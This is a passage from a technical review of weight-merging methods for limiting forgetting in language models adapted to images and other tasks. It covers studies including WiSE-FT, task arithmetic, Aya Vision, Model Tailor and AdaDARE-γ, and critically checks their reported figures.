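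Li, Lu and colleagues also prove that some point on the line between the two models is at least as good as either end. The result is trivial as stated, because the line includes its ends, but the argument behind it is useful. The old-task loss is flat at the base model, so a small step towards the adapted model barely raises it, while the new-task loss should already be falling. The claim about the new-task loss assumes that training moved roughly straight downhill, which a long run doesn't guarantee.

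The experiments compared ways of choosing the merging ratio on small image classifiers. At each new task, they merged two versions of the model, one trained under a constraint that protects the old tasks and one trained freely. On ten tasks made from the CIFAR-100 image set, average accuracy was 71.8% without merging, 74.7% with a crude ratio of 1/t for the t-th task, and 75.1% with the calculated ratio. On twenty tasks from MiniImageNet, the scores were 63.9%, 66.1% and 67.6%. In both cases, merging with the crude ratio gave more than half of the total improvement.

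### How closely real models follow the parabola

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used language models to test the part of this theory about the old task. They trained models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned them on code, and compared the rise in loss on general text with the rise predicted from the parabola for the same change in the weights. The predicted rise was usually too large. The prediction was accurate when fine-tuning used a small learning rate, and became less accurate with larger learning rates and with longer pre-training.

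That makes the 84% figure optimistic for heavily trained models. If the parabola is right at α = 0.4 but predicts twice the true damage at α = 1, the merge undoes only 68% of the true damage. Watts and colleagues measured only the fully fine-tuned models, so the actual share of damage that a merge undoes is unknown.

They also showed that changing the curvature changes how much a model forgets. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which makes the bowl flatter. After the same amount of learning on code, a 60-million-weight model pre-trained this way lost 0.1 on general text, while an ordinary one lost 0.5. The flatter model moved at least as far during fine-tuning, but its loss curved less in the direction it moved. For a model with 1 billion weights, Watts and colleagues used the method only late in training. It cut forgetting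 by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but didn't help after fine-tuning on music data.

Benchmark scores follow the theory only loosely. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Cocktail*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on nine text tasks separately. They averaged each result with the base model at α = 0.5 and tested the merged models on 30 tasks. The theory predicts that the merge should keep 75% of the gain and undo 75% of the damage. Three of the nine runs had lost more than a point on the other tasks:

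| Fine-tuned on | Target task: base, fine-tuned, merged (%) | 29 other tasks: base, fine-tuned, merged (%) | Gain kept | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 40.8, 94.4, 94.5 | 46.8, 38.6, 47.7 | 100% | 111% |
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 63.3, 95.5, 96.6 | 46.0, 38.9, 41.6 | 103% | 38% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 31.9, 85.8, 73.8 | 47.1, 36.5, 39.6 | 78% | 29% |

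The AG News result is close to ideal. The MRPC merge lost 12 points on its own task and still recovered less than a third of what the model had lost on other tasks. Part of the mismatch comes from measuring accuracy. An answer counts as correct even if the right option only narrowly beats the others, so a small change in loss can flip many answers or none. Merging improved results on the other tasks in all nine runs, including those where fine-tuning had not hurt them.

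### Linear mode connectivity

The parabolas describe the loss only close to each model, so the loss could still be high somewhere between the two. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the error barrier between two networks, which is the highest error on the straight line between their weights minus the average error of the two ends. They ignored barriers below 2 percentage points. They trained pairs of image classifiers that started from the same random weights but saw the data in different orders. For every network but the smallest, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both ends worked well.

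The barrier disappeared when each pair shared enough of its early training before splitting. One small network needed to share 3% of the run, and a larger network trained on the ImageNet image dataset needed 20%. So the two models need to start from a network that has already learned a good deal, not just from the same random weights.

The order of the units in a layer partly explains why averaging can work. Swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so even a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Song and Zheng point out that two networks trained separately settle on unrelated orderings, so averaging them mixes units that do different jobs. A model that starts as a copy of another keeps the same ordering, at least at first.

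A base model and its adapted version share all of pre-training, far more than 20% of a run. That is encouraging, but Frankle and colleagues varied only the order of the data, while a developer who adds speech changes the data itself. Song and Zheng also give a limit on how much worse the midpoint can be than the average of the two ends. This limit grows with the square of the distance between the ends, so a longer run that doubles the distance quadruples the limit.

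Later experiments found both smooth paths and ridges. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) merged a language model that answers directly with a version that reasons at length first. The merged model's behaviour changed smoothly and in one direction as the ratio moved from one model to the other. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) studied encoders that learn one task after another, and merged a freely trained version with one trained under a penalty for moving important weights. A fixed blend landed on a ridge, with a loss of 3.66. The best single ratio lowered the loss only to 3.49. Separate ratios for six kinds of weight lowered it to 3.11, which was still on the ridge, so choosing α more carefully did not get around it.

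A developer can look for a ridge of high loss with little compute by testing a few merged models on both text and the new modality. If a merged model does worse than both original models on the same task, the line between the original models' weights crosses a ridge.

### From robust image classifiers to task vectors

Researchers first used this kind of merge on image classifiers. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by matching it with a written caption. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five related sets of harder or unusual pictures, such as sketches, from 73.4% to 68.6%. An equal average of the old and new weights scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other sets, better than either model on both measures.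 They named the method WiSE-FT and recommended α = 0.5 when a developer has no other information.

In their experiments, runs with different learning rates could score within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but differ by as much as 8 points on the unusual pictures, so you can't tell from good results on the new task how much damage training did. In a simpler experiment that trained only the final layer, averaging the weights was mathematically identical to averaging the two models' output scores. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the original was more confident on the unusual pictures, so the average tended to follow whichever model was right. Averaging weights is not exactly equivalent to averaging output scores when all the layers are merged.

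Training noise can explain why a merge would beat the fine-tuned model on the task that model was trained for. The parabola alone can't, because it places the fine-tuned model at the minimum. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) treats every weight change as an ideal change plus a random error. The paper's method averages two copies trained on different slices of the data, so that some of the errors cancel. Merging with the base model instead shrinks the whole change, including the error. Suppose the ideal shift is 1 and the typical error is 0.5. Keeping the whole shift gives an expected loss of ½ × b × 0.5², or 0.125b. Keeping 80% of it gives ½ × b × (0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.10b.

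In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used the same average to add skills, a method they called PAINT. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine tasks it did badly, including reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, and chose α using held-out examples from both the new task and an old one. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Larger models kept more accuracy on both new and old tasks, and fine-tuning had changed their weights less in relative terms.

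PAINT balanced old and new tasks no better than stopping training early, using a lower learning rate or penalizing movement away from the original weights. Its advantage was that a developer could try every mixing ratio after a single training run. Merging also worked when a small CLIP model learned the nine tasks in a row. With a merge after each task, the model ended 11 points above the original on old and new tasks combined, compared with 4.6 points below after ordinary fine-tuning.

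*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a *task vector* as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, so the merged model is the base model plus α times the task vector. This form also allows sums of several task vectors and negative values of α. Adding two task vectors to CLIP gave a model that kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models, each fine-tuned on one task. Subtracting a task vector made by fine-tuning on toxic comments cut the toxic share of a GPT-2 model's output from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely changed its perplexity on ordinary text. Adding vectors worked worse after fine-tuning with high learning rates, which fits the later findings of Watts and colleagues.

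Wortsman and colleagues had tested only image classification and left language to future work. *LM-Cocktail* showed that the approach also works on text tasks, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that it helps with mathematical reasoning. Given several attempts at each problem, a merged 2-billion-weight Gemma model solved more problems than the final fine-tuned model. The merged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

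Other attempts at merging failed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) merged the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder. The merged model recovered little of what the programming version had lost, and was worse at some things the programming version could do. The researchers suspect that the two models' weights were further apart than in most merging studies. Under the squared-distance limit, merging would then be expected to work less well. *CFA* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 2-billion-weight image model to navigate, and tried nine merging ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. On the navigation task, merging trailed the researchers' own method by more than 15 points. They blame the assumption that the loss between the two models is bowl-shaped. But a merge gives up some of the new ability even when the loss is a perfect bowl,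 so the gap doesn't prove that there was a ridge between the models.

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the task vectors of different tasks are nearly perpendicular and guessed that this keeps them from interfering when combined. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that under standard assumptions a task vector behaves approximately like a gradient, so adding several resembles training on all the tasks together. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging preserves knowledge the models share and damages knowledge that only one of them has. Merging may therefore damage the lost text abilities that developers want to recover, since only the base model still has them.

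*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the ordinary angle between task vectors with a more specific condition. In a network where only the last layer trains, a weight change harms an old task only to the extent that it lies in directions the old task's inputs use. The ordinary angle doesn't account for which directions those are. In the two-weight example, the same shift harms the old task 100 times as much in weight 1 as in weight 2.

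## Interpolating between a language model and its image-trained version

On the encoder route, a developer can merge the whole language model with a single ratio. Dash and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this while building Aya Vision.

### How Aya Vision's developers chose 0.4

After image training, Dash and colleagues averaged the language model's weights with those of the chat model it had started from, and copied the encoder and connector unchanged. The connector was never trained with the merged language model, but its training began with the frozen chat model and ended with the image-trained one. This may help the merged model use images even when the image-trained model's share of the average is small.

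To choose the ratio, Dash and colleagues merged the 8B model at values of α from 0.3 to 1.0 (no merging) and tested the results in seven languages. They measured win rates against Pangea-7B, another multilingual image model, on m-ArenaHard for text and on their own AyaVisionBench for images. AyaVisionBench has 135 questions per language about pictures, with tasks such as reading charts and comparing two photographs. They also ran academic tests, which have fixed correct answers.

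As α fell, the text and image win rates both rose, but the image win rate levelled off at about α = 0.6 while the text win rate kept rising. Academic text scores rose quickly until α reached 0.5 and hardly changed after that, while academic image scores rose slightly. Dash and colleagues chose α = 0.4 for both the 8B and the 32B model.

The best ratio could be lower than 0.3, where the sweep stopped, since text answers had been improving as the ratio fell. Dash and colleagues also ran the sweep only on the 8B model. On four text tests, the 32B model averaged 64.8, hardly more than the 8B model's 64.4, and on IFEval it scored 4.3 points lower. They attribute the 32B model's weak academic results to its base model, but their table doesn't include that base model, so a badly chosen ratio could also be the reason.

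At α = 0.4, the 8B model still did 5.9% worse on open-ended text prompts than the chat model it came from. Dash and colleagues don't report this figure for their model before merging, so how much of the loss merging undid is unknown. Their win rates against Pangea-7B give indirect evidence.

### Merging against text replay

Dash and colleagues trained versions of the 8B model with 0%, 10% and 30% text-only data and left them unmerged. In a separate test, they trained one version with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, both without text-only data as far as their description shows, and merged each at α = 0.5. All win rates are against Pangea-7B in the same seven languages.

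| Training | Merged | Image win rate (%) | Text win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | No | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| 10% text data | No | 55.7 | 74.3 |
| 30% text data | No | 54.4 | 75.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | α = 0.5 | 67.2 | 72.8 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | α = 0.5 | 68.4 | 76.2 |

Dash and colleagues conclude that merging is more effective than replay. Their results support this for images, where the merged models beat the best replay model by more than 11 points. On text, the two methods did about equally well. Replaying 10% text data raised the text win rate by 24 points, which fits the strong protection Peng and colleagues got from replay in speech training.

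The experiment didn't include merging the models trained with replay, so it can't show whether combining replay and merging works better than either method alone. A developer who has suitable text data could use both.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Seven languages with 135 questions each make 945 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for one win rate and 2.3 for the difference between two. The true uncertainty is larger, because the seven languages use translations of the same 135 questions. The fall in the image win rate from 55.7% to 54.4% is less than one standard error, so it doesn't need Dash and colleagues' explanation that text takes up more of the model's capacity. Even the rise from 51.6% to 55.7% is less than two standard errors. But the merged models' lead on images is much too large to be chance.

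The unmerged model's image win rate against Pangea-7B was 51.6% in the replay test and 58.1% in a step-by-step test of each improvement to the system, where merging at 0.4 raised it to 70.0%. Both unmerged figures are for an 8B model trained on the improved image data, though the step-by-step test may have used a different set of languages. Merging helped by at least 11.9 points in either case, but the 6.5-point gap between two supposedly similar models is larger than any change replay made to the image win rate.

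Pangea-7B is a weak baseline. Over all 23 languages, the finished Aya Vision 8B model beat it on 80.0% of text prompts but beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only 61.6%. If two models each beat Pangea three times out of four, one could still beat the other by a wide margin, and Dash and colleagues didn't compare the replay models with the merged ones directly.

The judges were also language models. Dash and colleagues chose Claude for the image comparisons after testing three candidates on translated examples with known preferences. Claude was 6.4% more accurate than GPT-4o and 25.8% more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a sensible way to choose a judge, but the most accurate of the three could still be biased, for instance toward longer answers. All of these tests also used one family of models from one company.

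### Merging a model trained with LoRA

LoRA keeps its changes to the language model in a separate correction, so merging with the base model takes a very simple form:

merged = (1 − α) × base + α × (base + correction) = base + α × correction.

A developer only has to multiply the correction by α, and can try another ratio without keeping a second copy of the model.

The LoRA version of Aya Vision did as well as the fully fine-tuned one on images, where Dash and colleagues consider its 1.2-point lead to be noise. On academic image tests, the two scored 51.2% and 51.0%. On text, LoRA was 3.4 points ahead. They attribute this to the frozen language model and to the LoRA version staying closer to the base model's path through training, which should make it easier to merge. They don't report either version's scores in this test before merging, so LoRA may simply have caused less forgetting, leaving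 the merge less to repair.

### Why answers about images got better

Merging raised Aya Vision's image win rate by 11.9 points, although under the quadratic argument it should have made the model somewhat worse at images. Under that argument, a merged model at α = 0.4 keeps about 64% of the reduction in loss that image training brought.

The most likely reason is that the image win rate and the loss that image training reduced measure different things. The win rate comes from a judge comparing two written answers, so to win, a model has to see the picture correctly and write a full, fluent answer in the language of the question. Image training improves how well the model sees pictures but can damage its writing. The merged model sees pictures slightly less well than the image-trained one but recovers much of the writing quality.

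Several of Dash and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The largest gain in the step-by-step test came from better training answers, not from merging. The researchers had a language model rewrite the answers in the image datasets, which raised their average length from 14 words to 100, and added translations. The image win rate rose from 40.9% to 58.1%. About a third of the final training data still came from the original datasets, with their short answers, and the researchers acknowledge that this data harms the model's ability to converse. Merging mixes back in a chat model that was never trained on those short answers.

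Merging also improved academic image scores far less than it improved the judged answers. The finished 8B model won 52.7% of its judged image comparisons with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lost 37.7%, but it averaged 46.2 on six image benchmarks against Qwen's 50.0. If merging had mainly improved the model's visual perception, the academic scores should have risen more. Their small rise could come from averaging out training noise.

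*VFA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language ability limits image scores, by adding text-only training. It fine-tuned the base language models behind five image models on 100,000 text examples in many languages, then merged the resulting changes into the image models. This raised the average score on six multilingual image benchmarks for all five models, by 0.6 to 10.6 points. Training the image models directly on the same text lowered the average for four of the five.

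Much of the improvement in those averages comes from MaRVL, a test in which the model decides whether a statement about two pictures is true or false. Guessing scores about 50%, but the image model Idefics3 scored 26.5% before the merge, probably because it was giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. After the merge it scored 62.7%. Without MaRVL, the average gain falls from 10.6 to 5.5 points for Idefics3 and from 2.4 to 0.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though it is still positive for all five models. Part of what language training adds may be the ability to answer in the expected form, which would also help Aya Vision.

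Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, did something similar with mathematics. They shrank the changes that image training had made to LLaVA-NeXT-8B to 90% of their size and added 10% of the changes that mathematical training had made to a language model with the same base. They used questions that put varying amounts of the problem in the picture:

| Percentage correct | Before merging | After merging |
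|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematical questions | 25.4 | 28.9 |
| MathVista, general questions about pictures | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| MathVerse, most of the problem in the text | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| MathVerse, the whole problem in the picture | 16.0 | 17.4 |

The merged model got better on questions that depend on reasoning in words, and worse on general questions about pictures. On geometry and algebra, its answers grew to more than two and a half times their earlier length, and accuracy rose roughly in step with length. Other models improved less. InternVL2, with 76 billion weights, gained about one point per benchmark, and merging in most of the mathematical models that Chen and colleagues tried did not improve Idefics2, which had already trained on a lot of text.

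Both experiments added new language training, whereas Aya Vision's merge only restored the old. The experiments still show that an image model's score can rise when its language skills improve but its vision doesn't.

### A search model that paid for merging

*Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), from IBM Research, describes a model that generates no text, so it shouldn't show the rise if better writing is the explanation. The model turns page images and text queries into vectors, and a search system returns the pages whose vectors best match the query's. The IBM team built it on a text-search model, trained it with LoRA, and merged the result with the original.

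The IBM team tried several ratios on an earlier version. The scores are nDCG, which rates a ranked list of search results from 0 to 1. In the table, α is again the adapted model's share, though the IBM team uses it for the original model's share. The last two columns show the results with the parabola's predictions in brackets. "Image gain kept" is measured from the score at α = 0, and "text loss undone" from the score at α = 1.

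| α | Image search score | Change in text search score | Image gain kept | Text loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.830 | – | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | +0.017 | 98% (99%) | 30% (19%) |
| 0.8 | 0.807 | +0.031 | 93% (96%) | 54% (36%) |
| 0.7 | 0.782 | +0.040 | 85% (91%) | 70% (51%) |
| 0.5 | 0.718 | +0.051 | 66% (75%) | 89% (75%) |
| 0 | 0.503 | +0.057 | 0% | 100% |

Image search got worse at every step towards the text model, slowly at first and then faster, as expected from the parabola. The real model lost somewhat more image ability than predicted and recovered text ability faster than predicted. Merging made the usual trade-off between the two, with no gain on images, which supports the idea that Aya Vision's gain on images came from writing.

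The two models differ in other ways, though. The IBM team included text in about 7% of the training batches and trained the model to imitate a strong text-search model, so there was less text ability to recover. In the table, merging raises the text score by at most 0.057, while merging all the way back to the original text model lowers the image score by 0.327. The team chose α = 0.9, the only ratio at which the output that stores several vectors per page gained more on text than it lost on images. On 25 text-search tasks, the released model's single-vector output still averaged 0.592, compared with 0.621 for the original text model.

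Even at α = 0, which fully restores the language part, image search scored 0.503. The merge copies the encoder, the connector and a small output layer from the image-trained model, and these alone provide much of the image ability. This may be part of why Aya Vision's merge kept its image skills at a low α.

### Recovering reasoning in LLaVA

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, merged with the opposite emphasis, keeping most of the image model. To see how the base model affects the damage, they first compared three LLaVA image models with the language models they were built from on eight text tests. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 both started from Vicuna, and the third model used the LLaVA-1.6 recipe on Mistral, a stronger language model.

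The Mistral version got worse on seven of the eight tests, all but CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The two Vicuna versions matched or beat Vicuna on most tests. All three versions scored lower on GSM8K and higher on CommonsenseQA. LLaVA-1.6 had better image data than LLaVA-1.5 but similar text results, so Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude that the base model matters more than the image data. They also conclude that stronger language models lose more.

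The Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-1.6 differ only in the base model, so the base model must account for the difference in their results. But a comparison of only two base models can't establish whether strength is the property that matters. Vicuna and Mistral also differ in their training data and chat tuning, and a weak model's scores have less room to fall on any test.

To explain the gains on CommonsenseQA, Ratzlaff and colleagues read 60 questions that an image-trained model had answered correctly and its base model had missed. In 60% of them, the model could have learned the missing fact from a picture, such as where cars usually travel very fast. They didn't do the same for questions that both models missed or that only the base model got right. If 60% of all CommonsenseQA questions are about things one can see, the figure is not evidence that image training caused the gains.

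Ratzlaff and colleagues merged the models with a variant of TIES, a method that computes the difference between two models, discards the smallest changes and adds back a weighted share of the rest. They varied the base model's weight in the merge from 0.05 to 0.95. As the weight rose, text scores approached those of Mistral and image scores fell. At a weight of 0.1, the merged model recovered most of the lost text reasoning and did better than the original LLaVA on three of the five image tasks. Small weights brought similar gains on images when they merged the two Vicuna-based LLaVA models with Vicuna. They think that image questions need language reasoning as well as visual perception.

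The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the merge it describes. The formula subtracts the base model from the image model and adds a share of the difference to the image model, which would move the merged model further from the base model. The results show the reverse, so the sign is probably a mistake, but this leaves some doubt about exactly what a weight of 0.1 means.

If the merge used roughly α = 0.9, it recovered far more than the parabola predicts, since moving a tenth of the way back should undo only 19% of the damage. Trimming doesn't explain this, because it moves the merged model less. The reason may be that seven of the eight tests are multiple-choice, so a small shift in probability can turn many wrong answers into right ones. Dash and colleagues likewise found that academic text scores recovered early, while open-ended answers kept improving at lower values of α. A developer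 who tunes the merge ratio on multiple-choice tests may therefore stop too soon.

### Small models trained on a child's share of words

Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, tested merging where the theory gives less reason to expect success. They entered BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to an amount a child might hear or read, in this case 100 million words. They trained two language models with only six layers each, one on text alone and the other on the same text plus captioned pictures.

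The two models started from the same random weights and then trained separately, so the multimodal model never had fully trained text abilities to forget. Frankle and colleagues found that networks sharing only their random starting weights usually can't be averaged, which makes this a hard case for merging.

The best multimodal model scored 73.8% on BLiMP, only one point below the best text-only model's 74.8%. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Takmaz and colleagues saved the multimodal model at many points during training and merged each version with the text model that scored highest on BLiMP, using α = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2.

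Merging clearly helped the early versions, which is to be expected because they had seen little text and the text model was already at its best. Later in training, when the multimodal model's grammar began to worsen, the merge at α = 0.7 kept the score up. Takmaz and colleagues report no such benefit for the two merges with more of the text model. This would fit a ridge of high loss between the models, although they didn't look for one.

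Takmaz and colleagues checked image ability on Winoground, where the model has to match a picture to one of two captions that use the same words in a different order. Merging at α = 0.7 didn't lower the scores much and sometimes raised them. But guessing scores 50% on this test, and the best baseline from the competition's organizers reached only 56.2%, so merging had little room to lower the scores. The models also received each picture as a single averaged vector. The multimodal model beat the text-only one on tests of world knowledge and of keeping track of objects in a story, but they didn't measure how merging affected those gains.

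### Does 0.4 hold for a 3.35B model?

Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* describes a project to repeat the Aya Vision recipe on Tiny Aya, a language model that has 3.35 billion weights and covers more than 70 languages. The developers freeze the encoder and the language model, train a connector of about 12 million weights, then train a rank-256 LoRA correction of about 280 million weights, and finally merge the result with the original Tiny Aya. They ask whether 0.4 is still the right merge ratio, because a smaller model has fewer spare weights to absorb the change.

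In the quadratic argument, model size can affect the best ratio only by changing how sharply the two losses curve. If each weight in a small model matters more for text, the text loss would curve more sharply, and the best α would be lower than 0.4.

The developers have so far reported results only for the model before merging. On CVQA, a multiple-choice test about pictures from many cultures, Tiny Aya scored 25.6% without seeing the pictures, about what guessing gives, and 45.5% after training on English image data. Scores were about 50% in Portuguese and Spanish and about 21% in Sinhala. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (July 2026) mentions the gains from adding vision but gives no scores for a merged model.

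The developers plan to try ratios from 0.3 to 0.7. That range would test whether Aya Vision's ratio also suits their model, but it would miss an optimum near 0.9, where the IBM team settled.

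## Merging only some of the weights

A single ratio shrinks every change from training by the same proportion, whether the change helps with images, harms text or does neither. Selective methods rank the changes, keep those ranked most useful and return the other weights to their old values. The result depends on the ranking. In the two-weight example, keeping only the change that barely affects text gives a summed loss of 0.55, compared with 0.835 for the best single ratio, but keeping only the other change gives 5.5.

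### Keeping a tenth of the changes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tailor*, started from InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that could already process images, each built on the 7-billion-weight Vicuna. They trained each model on one more image task and tried to protect the image tasks it could already do. Their results therefore concern learning a new task rather than a new modality, and they ran no text-only benchmarks.

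For a weight that training shifted by d, the method computes two scores:

salience = |d|, and sensitivity = d² / (2h).

The Hessian is a table of how sharply the new-task loss curves for every pair of weights, and h is the weight's own diagonal entry in the inverse of this table. If the weights don't interact, h is 1/b and the sensitivity is ½ × b × d², which is the new-task gap that the parabola predicts at α = 0. A high sensitivity means that returning this weight to its old value would hurt the new task.

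The method rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, takes their weighted average, and keeps the top 10% of changes in each layer. It resets all other weights to their old values, then adjusts the kept weights, again using the inverted Hessian, to make up for the changes it removed. In InstructBLIP, this adjustment raised the average score on old tasks from 90.8 to 92.9 and the new-task score from 93.2 to 94.4.

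The method needs sample data only for the new task, because it assumes that changing fewer weights means less forgetting. Neither score measures how much the old tasks depend on a weight, so both weights in the two-weight example would rank equally.

The table shows the results after training on Flickr30k, a captioning dataset. Old-task scores are averages over eight tests. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

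| Model | Old tasks: original, fine-tuned, Model Tailor | New task: original, fine-tuned, Model Tailor | Gain kept | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93.6, 84.1, 92.9 | 82.8, 101.8, 94.4 | 61% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.5, 54.7, 60.2 | 3.5, 77.1, 75.4 | 98% | 51% |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues summarise the method as keeping about 99% of the original performance on old tasks and 97% of the fine-tuned performance on new ones. Neither of these runs reached both figures. InstructBLIP kept 99% on old tasks and 93% on new ones, while LLaVA kept 92% and 98%. These percentages also overstate the method's benefit, since InstructBLIP already reached 81% of the fine-tuned caption score before any training. Only InstructBLIP's connector was trained, so its language model never changed.

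One result conflicts with the derivation. Sensitivity is supposed to identify the weights that the new task needs, so relying on it more should help the new task. In the experiments, it helped the old tasks instead, and relying more on salience helped the new one. The combined score may still be useful, but the theory doesn't explain why.

### A retest without a plain average

In *AdaDARE-γ*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with better fine-tuning. For LLaVA-1.5, they trained 11 layers spread evenly through the network instead of the last 12. The fine-tuned model scored 93.2 on captions instead of 77.1 and forgot less.

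Xie and colleagues' own method extends DARE, which drops a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If DARE drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the rest by ten. Xie and colleagues instead give each change its own probability of being kept, which increases with the size of the change and the curvature of the new-task loss. They divide each kept change by its probability, then multiply all the kept changes by a factor γ. The method needs less computation than Model Tailor because it estimates the curvature from 128 new-task samples without inverting a Hessian.

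| LLaVA-1.5 | Average of eight old tasks | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 59.6 | 93.2 |
| DARE, 90% dropped | 60.2 | 91.9 |
| Model Tailor, 90% reverted | 64.2 | 91.9 |
| AdaDARE-γ, 90% dropped, γ = 0.5 | 65.6 | 90.1 |

AdaDARE-γ undid 94% of the damage and kept 96% of the gain, which looks excellent. But suppose a change d survives with probability q. Its expected value after the merge is

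q × (d / q) × γ = γ × d,

and this holds for every weight, whatever q is. On average, then, the method produces an ordinary merge with a single ratio of α = γ, and the selection only adds random variation around it. The same calculation with γ = 1 explains why DARE barely reduced forgetting.

The results tables leave out the obvious control, a plain average at α = 0.5. Xie and colleagues show that at high drop rates, their method of choosing which weight changes to keep gives better captions than DARE's random choice. This supports choosing carefully when 90% of the changes must be dropped, but it doesn't show that dropping them helps. They also tuned γ for their own method, whereas Model Tailor keeps its selected changes at full strength. On InstructBLIP trained to answer questions about pictures, AdaDARE-γ scored higher on the new task (57.2 against 54.4), but Model Tailor scored higher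 on average across all the tasks (91.6 against 90.4).

### Weighting models by how far they moved

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who compared Qwen2 with its image and video versions, also tried to merge them into one model that handles text, images and video. They first looked for a part of the network that they could leave unmerged.

Each attention step consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues switched off one head at a time in Qwen2-VL-7B and tested the model on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. The intact model scores 49.44%. Switching off any head lowered the score substantially, and heads in the early layers mattered most. They concluded that image training had modified all the weights, so a merge should cover all of them.

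The conclusion doesn't follow from the test. A head can be essential for answering image questions even if image training barely changed it, because the model also needs it to read the question. Finding out which heads image training made important would require running the same test on the original Qwen2 with text questions and comparing the results.

Their weighted merge works separately on each weight matrix. For every adapted model, they compute the average absolute shift of that matrix from its value in Qwen2. A softmax turns the three shifts into shares that add up to 1. The base model gets a share α₀, which they set by hand, and the adapted models divide the rest:

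merged = α₀ × base + (1 − α₀) × (share-weighted average of the adapted models).

Qwen2-VL's average shift was ten times those of the two LLaVA models, but the formula as written gives all three almost equal shares. Softmax responds to the difference between numbers, not their ratio, and weights in a language model are typically only a few hundredths in size. If the shifts were 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001, for example, the shares would be 33.35%, 33.32% and 33.32%. For Qwen2-VL to get half, its shift would have to exceed the others by 0.69, far more than the size of the weights themselves. With α₀ = 0.25, the merge would be practically the same as an equal average of all four models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues don't give the value of α₀ in their description of the merge.

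Their equal averages with and without the base model help separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of the base model's share.

| Test | Qwen2-7B | Equal average, three adapted models | Equal average, plus Qwen2-7B | Weighted merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 35.1 | 40.0 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| IFEval | 58.2 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| MATH | 60.0 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| GPQA | 13.6 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
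| HumanEval+, one attempt | 54.2 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 15.9 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| MMMU | – | – | 48.78 | 48.11 |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | – | – | 56.89 | 61.04 |

Most of the recovery on text comes from including the base model, which added 4.6 points on IFEval and 2.2 on MATH. The weighting changed those scores by −0.1 and +0.9. It helped more on HarmBench, where the 5-point improvement corresponds to about 10 of 200 prompts. On GPQA, all the scores are below chance.

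Even without the base model, the average scored at least 4.8 points higher on IFEval than any of the models in it. Averaging three adapted models reduces each one's changes to a third of their strength, so it works much like merging each of them with the base.

The weighted merge came close to Qwen2-VL on images (48.11 against 49.44 on MMMU) and video (61.04 against 62.84). Its 4-point lead over the equal average on Video-MME is hard to explain if the shares were nearly equal. A smaller base share could explain the better video score, but not the better scores on MATH and HarmBench. The code may scale the shifts before the softmax, a step the formula doesn't show.

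A larger shift doesn't mean more forgetting, either. LLaVA-OneVision moved a tenth as far from Qwen2 as Qwen2-VL did, but scored 20 points lower on IFEval.

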